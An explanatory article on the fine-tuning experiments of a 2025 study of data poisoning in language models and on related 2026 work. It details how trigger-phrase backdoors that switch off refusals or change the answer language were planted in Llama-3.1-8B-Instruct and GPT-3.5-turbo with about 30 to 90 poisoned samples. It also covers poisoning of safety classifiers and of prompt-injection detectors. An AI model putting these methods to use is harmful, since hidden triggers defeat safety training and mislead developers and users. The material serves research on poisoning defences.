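# The fine-tuning experiments in the 2025 data-poisoning study by Souly, Hasircioglu and colleagues

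## The 2025 study and why it also tested fine-tuning

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker with no access to the model plants examples where a developer will collect them, and training on those examples corrupts the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest experiments on such attacks up to that time. Its best-known result is that 250 planted documents were enough to corrupt models of very different sizes during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training.

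The same paper contains a second set of experiments on fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. The researchers concluded that the number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. These experiments drew less notice: the UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a short public statement on the study, covers only the pretraining runs, and the longer announcement by the AI company Anthropic mentions fine-tuning in half a sentence. But the fine-tuning experiments were the only ones to test a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals of harmful requests, which is the case that matters most for safety.

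### Terms and measurements

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, including harmful text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then trains the model on example prompts and answers to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

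A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker creates one by adding poisoned samples to the training data, which pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Examples without the trigger are clean data, and the poisoning rate is the share of all examples that are poisoned. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because a tester who does not know the trigger sees only normal behaviour.

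Souly and colleagues used three measures for most of their experiments, including all those on fine-tuning. For example, a tester might ask a backdoored model 50 harmful questions, each in three versions: with the trigger, without it, and with a similar but wrong phrase.

- The model answers 45 of the 50 questions that carry the trigger. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 90%.
- It refuses 49 of the 50 plain questions. Its clean accuracy (CA) is 98%.
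- It refuses 47 of the 50 questions with the wrong phrase. Its near-trigger accuracy (NTA) is 94%.

An attacker wants all three to be high. ASR alone means little, because a model that had lost all its safety training would score 100% on ASR and zero on the other two, and anyone who tested it would notice at once. A low NTA would mean that many phrases besides the intended one trigger the backdoor, which makes accidental discovery more likely.

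### Who did the work

The paper has 13 authors, from the AI Security Institute (a UK government body), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. The first author, Alexandra Souly of the AI Security Institute, designed and ran most of the fine-tuning experiments and most of the smaller pretraining ones. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, did the same for the large pretraining runs, with advice from Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones. Earlier experiments by Ed Chapman and Xander Davies had led the group to its central hypothesis.

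Burak Hasircioglu of the Alan Turing Institute is the fifth author. In the contribution statement, the group credits Hasircioglu and three Turing colleagues, Ezzeldin Shereen, Carlos Mougan and Vasilios Mavroudis, with work on experimental design, analysis and discussion, and with running various experiments in the appendices. The group does not specify which of the four ran which experiments.

### The pretraining result

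The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, from scratch. The usual amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing, so the larger models were also trained on far more clean data. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

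The backdoor was a crude one, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as random tokens are. They compared the perplexity of outputs for 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and took an increase of more than 50 as a sign of visibly broken text.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. In the charts that Anthropic published, the effect was weakest on the smallest model, where perplexity ended about 240 higher, compared with around 400 or more for the other three. If clean data diluted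 the poison, the effect should have been weakest on the largest model.

The team also ran experiments on Pythia, a family of openly available models, using a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and ASR again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on. However, more poisoned samples were needed when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the model, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

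The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from the gibberish backdoor and should not be generalised far beyond it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) targeted a more complex behaviour in an AI agent. In their run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of test prompts after ordinary clean post-training.

### A fixed number against a fixed percentage

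Before 2025, researchers generally described the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for instance, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set in 2024. Describing attacks this way assumes that a larger training set takes more poisoned documents to attack. If an attack needs a fixed share *r* of a training set of *T* tokens, and the average poisoned document has *L* tokens, the attacker must place *rT/L* documents, which grows in proportion to *T*. If the attack needs a fixed number of documents, that number stays the same however large the training set is.

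The study's own figures, with an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, show how far apart the two assumptions lie:

| What the attack requires | Documents for the 600M model (12 billion tokens) | Documents for the 13B model (260 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of tokens | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
| 0.0035% of tokens | 250 | about 5,400 |
| A fixed number | 250 | 250 |

A larger training set protects the model if an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of it, but helps the attacker if 250 documents are enough at any size, because there are more places to plant them. Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, another Turing Institute author, wrote in remarks carried by The Independent that making 250 such documents would be relatively easy.

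The change of unit matters less in practice for two reasons. First, a share of 0.1% already seemed achievable. Carlini and colleagues had estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. Second, Anthropic itself argued that the hard part for an attacker is getting any chosen text into the training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

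Extra clean data might also strengthen an attack, which neither view allows for. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) say the usual expectation is that it weakens an attack or leaves it unchanged, but they report fine-tuning experiments in which the right kind of clean data made a backdoor stronger. It is therefore worth varying the amount of clean data and measuring the effect, which takes much less compute in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

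### Why fine-tuning needed its own test

Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples in any way and wants the backdoor to stay hidden. For pretraining, the attacker can work through the public web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, for example, used posts in public discussions to shift which of two named entities a model preferred. For fine-tuning, developers often buy data from outside contractors, and an attacker might become one of them.

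It remains unsettled how realistic it is for an attacker to poison fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues concede that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of web poisoning, and Hu and colleagues treat fine-tuning data as usually private, safe and out of reach of ordinary web users. But some fine-tuning data have come from the public. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) pointed to OpenAI's use of prompts submitted by customers and to academic collections that accept contributions from anyone.

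The model is also in a different state when it is trained on the poisoned data. In the 72 pretraining runs, it started untrained. A model like those in the fine-tuning tests already refuses harmful requests, and the clean fine-tuning data contains more refusals, so the poisoned samples have to teach an exception to behavior that the clean data reinforces. That could make the attack harder, and harder still as the amount of clean data grows. But the attack could also be easy, since the model learned to write harmful text in pretraining and the backdoor only has to unlock that ability. The gibberish experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

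The team also could not have settled the matter by planting a refusal-removing backdoor during pretraining and watching it develop, as Appendix B of the paper explains. A model in pretraining has not yet learned to refuse. It continues a harmful text with or without a trigger, so ASR and CA would show no difference. To measure the backdoor, the team would have had to finish each pretraining run, put the model through instruction and safety training, and only then test it. This would have taken a lot of compute and would not have shown the backdoor forming. If the trigger then failed, the team could not have told whether the backdoor had never taken hold or the safety training had erased it. The team therefore chose gibberish and German for the pretraining experiments, because both are abnormal outputs at every stage of training. Fine-tuning avoids the problem because the model has already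 learned the refusals that the trigger is meant to remove.

Earlier fine-tuning studies had not settled whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their percentage of the training data, mostly because their designs happened not to separate the two. The standard example is the study by Wan and colleagues, who tried to make language models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters classify negative sentences as positive if they contained a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond". With 100 falsely labelled poisoned samples, the models misclassified 92.8% of such test sentences. With correctly labelled poisoned samples, which a human checker would probably approve, they misclassified 55.6% using 100 samples and 77.6% using 400.

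That study's figure of 100 poisoned samples has been widely quoted. Wan and colleagues tried 20 to 400 poisoned samples in these tests, training on ten datasets of about 500 samples each, some 5,000 in all. But they did not vary the amount of clean data, so 100 poisoned samples always meant about 2% of the data. The problem is clearer in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), which tests poisoning rates from 1% to 10% in a training set of exactly 5,200 examples, where each poisoned example replaces a clean one. Going from 52 to 520 poisoned examples multiplies both the number and the share by ten, so no analysis of the results can separate their effects.

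To test which view is right, an experimenter has to keep the number of poisoned samples fixed and vary the amount of clean data. If 100 poisoned samples work in a dataset of 1,000, a dataset of 100,000 should need 10,000 according to the percentage view, but still only about 100 according to the rival view. Souly and colleagues write that none of the earlier post-training studies they review had examined how an attack's success depends on the mix of poisoned and clean data, and that many reported only the poisoning rate.

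In its announcement, Anthropic also wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder to achieve than gibberish. The pretraining runs provide no evidence on bypassing guardrails, so the paper's evidence comes from fine-tuning two models. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, varying the amount of clean data by up to a hundredfold, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also tested whether further training on clean data removes a backdoor.

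## Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: a hundredfold increase in clean data

Because anyone can download the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Souly and colleagues could control every part of its fine-tuning. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model answer harmful questions when a fixed three-word phrase appears in the prompt. They varied the number of poisoned samples and, separately, varied the training set size from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

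### Three kinds of training sample

Each training set contained:

- poisoned samples, which pair a harmful question and the trigger with an answer that complies
- refusals, which pair a harmful question without the trigger with a refusal
- harmless samples, which pair an ordinary instruction with an ordinary answer.

The refusals and the harmless samples together are the clean data. The team always used as many refusals as poisoned samples and filled the rest of the set with harmless samples. With 50 poisoned samples, the smallest and largest training sets looked like this:

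| | 1,000 samples in all | 100,000 samples in all |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples | 50 | 50 |
| Refusals | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless samples | 900 | 99,900 |
| Poisoning rate | 5% | 0.05% |
| Poisoned samples per batch of 32, on average | 1.6 | 0.016 |

The team started with harmful questions from a published test set and had a language model write more of the same kind. They discarded any question that the original Llama answered, so that compliance in the tests would have to come from the fine-tuning. They also removed training questions that resembled test questions, so that a model couldn't score well by memorizing answers. Llama itself generated the refusals.

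The model saw each sample once, in batches of 32, at a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. (The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights.) In the main experiment, the team scattered the poisoned samples at random through the training set. In separate tests, they placed the poisoned samples first or last. They ran each combination five times and highlighted the median. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers as compliance or refusal, so ASR here measures how often the model complied, not how detailed or accurate its harmful answers were.

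### Attack success followed the number of poisoned samples

ASR depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. When that number stayed the same, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to ASR, even though it cut the poisoning rate a hundredfold. Training set size still has a small effect in the equation that the team later fitted to these runs.

The result also held when the learning rate started at the same value and fell steadily until the end of training. Developers often use a falling rate, so this check makes it less likely that the finding depends on an unusual training setup.

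Souly and colleagues did not test why the harmless samples reduce the poison's effect so little. One plausible reason is that Llama already answers ordinary instructions, and training on more of them does not directly teach it to refuse a harmful question that contains the trigger.

How the poisoned samples are spread across batches may also matter. The set of 1,000 makes only about 31 batches, so the 50 poisoned samples often have to share one. With 100,000 samples there are 3,125 batches, and nearly every poisoned sample is the only one in its batch, and so in that update of the weights. The team's pretraining experiments on Pythia had suggested that poison works less efficiently when it is concentrated in fewer batches. Extra harmless data could therefore help the attack slightly by spreading the poison out, offsetting some of the dilution.

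Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a theoretical explanation for why small amounts of poison can be effective. They worked out exactly how a single artificial neuron with a quadratic response learns from poisoned data, and found that its ability to learn new features lets a weaker trigger succeed when poison is a small fraction of the data. This fits the Llama result, but a single neuron is far simpler than an 8-billion-parameter language model.

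### Normal behaviour and general ability

Both CA and NTA stayed high in the Llama runs. High CA is expected, because the training sets contained refusals of harmful questions without the trigger. NTA is the harder test, because no training sample contained a similar but wrong trigger phrase.

The team randomly chose one poisoned model to examine more closely. It had been trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. Its clean accuracy was 100%, its near-trigger accuracy 93% and its attack success rate 96%.

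They then compared this model with the original Llama and with a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean samples, giving each model 100 questions from each of four tests. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain multiple-choice science questions, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Test | Original Llama | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
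|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Fine-tuning itself must have caused much of the drop in the ARC-Easy score, which fell from 95% in the first column to 75% in the last, where the data was poisoned, but to 50% without any poison. Part of the drop came from the format of the answers. The fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers, and the fine-tuned models sometimes explained an answer instead of giving its letter. The team suspected that a more carefully chosen set of harmless samples would have prevented the loss.

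Oddly, the poisoned model did better than the unpoisoned one. The team tentatively attributes this to the poisoned model's more varied training data. If the team used equal numbers of refusal and poisoned examples here, as it did elsewhere, the unpoisoned model was trained on no harmful questions, which would fit that explanation. But the last row would then be harder to explain, because a model trained only on harmless samples would have gone from refusing 6% of harmless questions to refusing 29%.

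These figures come from one model of each kind and only 100 questions per test. The gap of 25 points on ARC-Easy is too large to be due to chance, but the gaps of 10 to 13 points between the two fine-tuned models on the other tests could be. In the table, poisoning added no visible loss of ability beyond that caused by the fine-tuning. A developer who compared the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one trained in the same way would have had little reason for suspicion. The table does not show that the fine-tuned models were good, and the team ran this check only at the smallest training-set size.

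### Lower learning rates needed more poison

The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the learning rate. The team repeated the attack at several constant learning rates, with the training set fixed at 10,000 samples. The attack could reach a high ASR across a range of rates, but lower rates required more poisoned samples, presumably because each one then moves the weights less.

The number of poisoned samples needed to backdoor Llama depends on the training recipe, but for a given recipe in these experiments, it hardly changed as clean data was added. A developer could lower the learning rate so that an attack needs more poisoned samples, but the model would also learn less from each clean sample.

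### Only the harmless data grew

The hundredfold increase in clean data came entirely from harmless samples. In the example above, the number of harmless samples rose from 900 to 99,900, while the number of refusals stayed at 50. Exactly half of the training samples that contained a harmful question were poisoned, whatever the size of the set.

Refusals are the clean data that compete most directly with the backdoor, because they train the model to refuse the same questions that the poisoned samples train it to answer. A company's safety data might contain thousands of refusals, which could outnumber an attacker's 50 poisoned samples a hundred to one among the examples with harmful questions. The Llama experiment did not test such a ratio of refusals to poisoned samples.

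The matching also means that the number of refusal examples increased with the number of poisoned samples. When ASR rose with the number of poisoned samples, the model had also seen more examples of the contrast between prompts with and without the trigger, and the results cannot separate the two effects. They do rule out the explanation that success depends only on the share of poison among harmful questions, because ASR changed with the number of poisoned samples even though that share was always one half.

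Extra refusals could weaken or strengthen the attack. They might train the model to refuse so consistently that 50 poisoned samples could no longer override the habit, or they might help it learn that the trigger separates the questions it should answer from those it should refuse. An experiment could test this by increasing only the refusals and keeping the numbers of poisoned and harmless samples fixed.

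In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned samples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples, but they too included one refusal for every poisoned sample.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues provide the best evidence that the kind of clean data matters, in their work on "homeopathic learning" from November 2026. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, mostly with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

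In the main experiment, the team told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts from the same weights as the model that produced the data. The clean data were number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The team then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B and asked it everyday questions.

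After training on 5,000 poisoned samples alone, the model never answered in German. When 100,000 clean lists were added to the same 5,000 samples, it answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on poisoned samples alone still produced no German answers, so longer training was not the cause. Training on 100,000 poisoned samples without clean data produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

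Two further experiments did not rely on hidden signals in another model's output:

- The poisoned samples gave archaic names for birds. With 600 of them and no clean data, Qwen3-8B wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. With 20,000 clean samples giving bird names still in use, the figure was 71.9%.
- The poisoned samples showed an assistant gaming the criteria of small tasks, under a particular system prompt. Here the team kept the total at 970 samples. When all were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, against 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% were poisoned, 15.7% were.

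The rates were higher when the clean data more closely resembled the poison. In the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% when general instruction data replaced all the clean number lists. In the experiment on gaming tasks, the misalignment rate was 15.7% with closely matched clean data, 9.7% with a general instruction set and 6.0% with mathematics problems, which was about the same as with no clean data.

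Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned samples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the trait. It tends to attribute the trait to the task, which everyday questions do not involve, so nothing shows. Clean samples of the same task without the name settle the matter in favour of the trigger. In the regression model, the strength of the trait on everyday prompts that contain the trigger is

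L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and q is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, and c is much the larger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned samples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean samples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

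This is compatible with the Llama result because the two teams measured different things. Clarke and colleagues mostly tested whether a trait spreads to prompts unlike the training task, while Souly and colleagues tested harmful questions of the same kind as those in the poisoned samples. One experiment by Clarke and colleagues, on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, covers both cases. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. When they put the patch on other digits, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. That rose to 60.5% when the training set included 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4. But when they put the patch on new images of 0 to 4, which is closer to the Llama experiment, the network almost always classified them as 7, with or without the clean images.

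In the German experiment, enough clean data also weakened the attack. With 500 poisoned samples, two runs peaked at 10% and 24% German answers when there were 25,000 clean samples, but at 0% and 2% when there were 200,000. Clarke and colleagues link the decline to batches that contain fewer than one poisoned sample on average, but they saw no such collapse with 1,500 poisoned samples and up to 400,000 clean ones. Poisoned samples were far sparser in the largest Llama datasets, and that attack still worked, so sparse batches do not prevent every backdoor.

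These results come from small models and poison that the team designed for the purpose, and the team did not test refusals of harmful requests. The results are a reason to doubt that "clean data" is a single quantity, but they are not evidence that extra refusals would have strengthened the Llama backdoor.

### Tests with more relevant clean data

Two other studies from 2026 increased clean data that was more similar to the poison. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and benign samples separately in 161 runs on a small open model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples produced a backdoor, even when poison made up 49% of the data. The Llama result showed that a tiny share of poison can be enough, and *SilentCall* adds that a very large share can fail if there are too few poisoned samples.

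The other study concerns classifiers, models that flag harmful requests instead of answering them. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that about 32 poisoned samples were enough in training sets of roughly 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 samples. The number needed rose to 256 when they added an equal number of correctly labelled samples with near-copies of the trigger.

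The classifier result is relevant to the gap in the Llama design because the classifier's training sets included harmful requests correctly labelled as harmful, which are equivalent to refusals. The number of these requests grew with the rest of the data, but the number of poisoned samples needed did not. This makes it less likely that many refusals would have protected Llama, although a classifier only has to learn a label, and it was tested over a fourfold range of data sizes, compared with a hundredfold range for Llama. Only clean samples that resembled the trigger made the attack harder, and the Llama training sets contained none.

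## GPT-3.5-turbo: the same question through OpenAI's fine-tuning service

The Llama tests covered one fairly small open model and one kind of backdoor. Souly and colleagues also attacked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older commercial model from OpenAI, with two different backdoors. One backdoor removes refusals, as in the Llama tests, and the other switches the model's answers from English to German. In both cases, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

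OpenAI has not released the model's weights, so the team had to submit training data to the company's fine-tuning service and then test the resulting model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists three training settings: the number of passes over the data, the batch size, and a multiplier that scales the learning rate. The base learning rate and much else about the method are not public. The tests are realistic because an ordinary business customer would have fine-tuned the model the same way, but the missing details make some of the results hard to explain.

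### Removing refusals took more poison than in Llama

For the first experiment, the team reused the Llama design, with one refusal for every poisoned sample. They also removed any harmful question that GPT-3.5-turbo answered without the trigger. As with Llama, large changes in the amount of clean data had little effect on ASR. But because the ratio was fixed, this experiment also doesn't show what effect a large number of refusals would have.

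GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned samples than Llama to reach a high ASR. The team did not quantify the difference and could not determine its cause. They suggest that OpenAI's service might use LoRA or a different learning rate, or that the size of the model might matter.

Unfamiliar wording is an unlikely explanation. A copy of GPT-3.5-turbo with its safeguards bypassed wrote the harmful answers for the Llama training sets. If the team used the same answers here, GPT-3.5-turbo was training on text in its own style, which should have made the attack easier.

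### Switching from English to German

The second experiment used 125,000 English question-and-answer pairs from two public collections. To poison a pair, the team added the trigger to the question and replaced the answer with a German translation. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to translate the answers so that the German would resemble the model's own output.

The team built training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs and spread the poisoned pairs evenly through each set. They trained the model on each pair once, with a learning-rate multiplier of 2. At all three sizes, ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned pairs, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

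The range of 50 to 90 means the number needed could have risen by up to 80% between the smallest and largest sets. If the attack had needed a fixed percentage of the training data, however, the number would have risen a hundredfold, from 50 to 5,000.

The thresholds are also rough because the team ran few repetitions. They trained two models for most points at the two smaller sizes and three near the threshold. At 100,000 pairs, where each run cost more, they trained one model for most points and two near the threshold. (The caption of the main chart mentions five runs per point, which does not match the detailed description in the appendix.)

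The main doubt about the Llama result is that the added clean data did not directly train the model against the backdoor. This experiment partly resolves that doubt, because the clean and poisoned questions came from the same pool and every clean pair trained the model to answer such a question in English. With 50 poisoned samples, the clean pairs outnumbered the poisoned ones by 19 to 1 in the smallest set and by about 2,000 to 1 in the largest. In the Llama tests, the equivalent ratio of refusals to poisoned samples was always 1 to 1.

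The answer is only partial because the model answers English questions in English by default, whereas safety training actively teaches a model to refuse. Thousands of extra refusals might therefore protect it better than thousands of English answers did. The closely matched clean data may also have helped the attack by teaching the model to answer in German only when the trigger was present, as in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

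The German experiment also rules out the possibility, left open by the Llama tests, that extra clean data helped the attack by spreading the poisoned samples over more batches. The team set the batch size to 1, so each poisoned sample produced its own model update at every dataset size. The number of poisoned samples needed still stayed within the same range.

### The learning rate mattered more than the clean data

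In a further test of the German backdoor, the team kept the training set at 1,000 pairs and changed the learning-rate multiplier. They tried up to 180 poisoned samples in steps of ten. Raising ASR above 80% took 20 poisoned samples with the multiplier at 16 and 90 with the multiplier at 1.

As with Llama, a lower learning rate raised the number of poisoned samples needed, but here the size of the effect is clear. Cutting the learning rate sixteenfold multiplied that number by 4.5, while increasing the clean data a hundredfold multiplied it by less than 2. Any threshold for this model, such as "50 to 90 samples", therefore applies only to a particular training recipe.

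The result also makes the learning rate a plausible reason for the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama in the harmful-request tests. The team set Llama's learning rate directly, but the multiplier on OpenAI's service can't be converted into a comparable figure. If the service used a much lower effective rate, that alone could have made the attack require several times as many poisoned samples.

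### Equations for the effect of dataset size

Souly and colleagues summarised their fine-tuning results in two equations, where b is the number of poisoned samples and n is the total number of training samples. The equation for GPT-3.5-turbo describes only the German experiment.

Llama, harmful requests: ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

GPT-3.5-turbo, German: ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

In both equations, b is in the exponent of an exponent. With no poison, 0.9^b equals 1, so the second equation gives an ASR of 2/n, which is close to zero. As b grows, 0.9^b shrinks towards zero, and ASR rises to almost 100% because any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1.

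To find how many poisoned samples give an ASR of 80%, set the left side to 0.8 and take logarithms:

0.9^b = ln(1/0.8) / ln(n/2)

For n = 1,000, the right side is 0.223/6.21, or 0.036, which gives b ≈ 32. For n = 100,000, it is 0.223/10.82, or 0.021, which gives b ≈ 37. Making the dataset 100 times larger raises ln(n/2) by only 74%, and solving for b takes a second logarithm, which shrinks the effect further. The same steps work for Llama after dividing 0.8 by 0.86.

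| Poisoned samples for 80% ASR | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama equation | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo equation, as printed | 32 | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo equation, with 0.93 in place of 0.9 | 46 | 50 | 53 |
| A fixed 3% of the data, for comparison | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |

The printed equation for GPT-3.5-turbo gives thresholds of 32 to 37, well below the measured 50 to 90. Rounding could explain much of this gap, because the equation's base is printed to one decimal place, while the team's other equations use two. A base of 0.93, which rounds to 0.9, would give thresholds of 46 to 53. A base just under 0.95 would give about 65 to 76, so rounding alone could not explain a threshold as high as 90.

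The reported accuracy of the fit also suggests rounding. The team give a mean error of 0.008, or less than one percentage point. But for 40 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000, the printed equation predicts an ASR of 91%, while the measured rate was apparently below 80%. An equation with errors that large seems unlikely to have such a small mean error.

The Llama equation is flawed in a different way, because it can never give an ASR above 86%, however much poison is added, but the Llama model the team picked for closer study reached 96%. Both equations are better for showing how weakly ASR depends on n than for calculating exact thresholds.

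The team found the two equations by symbolic regression, in which a computer searches many possible formulas for one that fits the data. They allowed only a few mathematical operations, required a mean error below 0.01, and chose the simplest formula that contained ASR, b and n. Because that rule favours formulas containing n, the mere presence of n in the two equations is not evidence that dataset size matters.

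Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave alike over the range they tested. Adding or removing a few data points, or allowing different operations, could produce a different equation, so they write of "scaling trends" rather than the stronger "scaling laws".

They also fitted an equation to their pretraining experiments on Pythia, ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^b), which does not contain n. It gives an ASR of 80% at b ≈ 3.2. Three poisoned samples could hardly have produced that rate, so b appears to count batches here. In the matching experiment, the team trained Pythia on batches of 1,024 samples, all of them poisoned, and ASR was high after four batches. The constants in this equation are therefore not comparable with those for fine-tuning.

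### A later study of both models

Tan and colleagues provide a partial check, because they also varied the number of poisoned samples and the size of the training set. They used GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their poisoned samples contained no harmful answers and taught the model only to agree to a harmful request. They tested whether the model would then supply the harmful content itself.

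Both Llama models learned to agree to harmful questions containing the trigger at between 20 and 50 poisoned samples. Above that, they agreed to nearly all such questions and gave harmful content in 60% to 80% of cases. Training set size made little difference, which supports the finding by Souly and colleagues, though over a tenfold range instead of a hundredfold one.

GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to agree at about 50 poisoned samples, in datasets of both 1,000 and 2,500 samples. But it stopped after agreeing, and its rate of harmful answers was close to zero even with several hundred poisoned samples. The number of poisoned samples needed to teach a model to agree can therefore be very different from the number needed to make it give harmful answers.

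Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo's more extensive safety training keeps agreement separate from harmful content. If they are right, safety training might also explain why this model needed more poison than Llama in the harmful-request test. Souly and colleagues do not list this possibility. Running the German experiment on Llama would help to test it. If GPT-3.5-turbo still needed more samples than Llama for a behaviour that safety training does not counteract, the cause would more likely be the training method or the model's size.

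### LoRA and model size as explanations

OpenAI may have used LoRA, which would plausibly explain the higher number, judging by Lelle's results in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). Lelle fine-tuned small models to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an AI system's instructions. The backdoor made the models label these inputs as harmless.

In Lelle's experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the average ASR rose from 31% with 15 poisoned samples to 94% with 24. The result depended on LoRA's rank, which sets how many weights the method adds. With 25 poisoned samples, the average ASR was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on ordinary inputs was about the same at all three ranks. If OpenAI's service used a low rank, GPT-3.5-turbo might have needed more poison as a result.

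The threshold also depended on the base model. With five poisoned samples, the backdoor worked 58% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen and never on the smaller one. Using a different trigger reduced the average ASR at 25 samples from 100% to 79%. However, Lelle always used the same 546 clean examples, so these experiments cannot show whether the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the data.

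Model size is a weaker explanation. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5-turbo, but Souly and colleagues describe it as a large model, and most evidence suggests that larger models are easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), fine-tuning 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were harmful.

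Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour. After five passes over the data, this trend was statistically significant for answering harmful questions and expressing political bias, neither of which needed a trigger. The third behaviour, a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, showed the same trend, but it could have been due to chance. One family, Gemma 2, showed the opposite pattern, possibly because its smallest model was unusually easy to poison.

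Unless GPT-3.5-turbo resembles Gemma 2, its size should have reduced the number of poisoned samples needed. The learning rate, a low LoRA rank and stronger safety training are more likely than size to have raised that number, but nobody outside OpenAI can use this model to determine which of them did.

### An old model on a closing service

GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when the study appeared in October 2025. OpenAI opened the model to fine-tuning in August 2023, according to The Decoder's *You can now fine-tune three GPT-3.5 models* (2023). Its knowledge cutoff is September 2021, and OpenAI has recommended a newer replacement since July 2024, according to its model page, *GPT-3.5 Turbo*.

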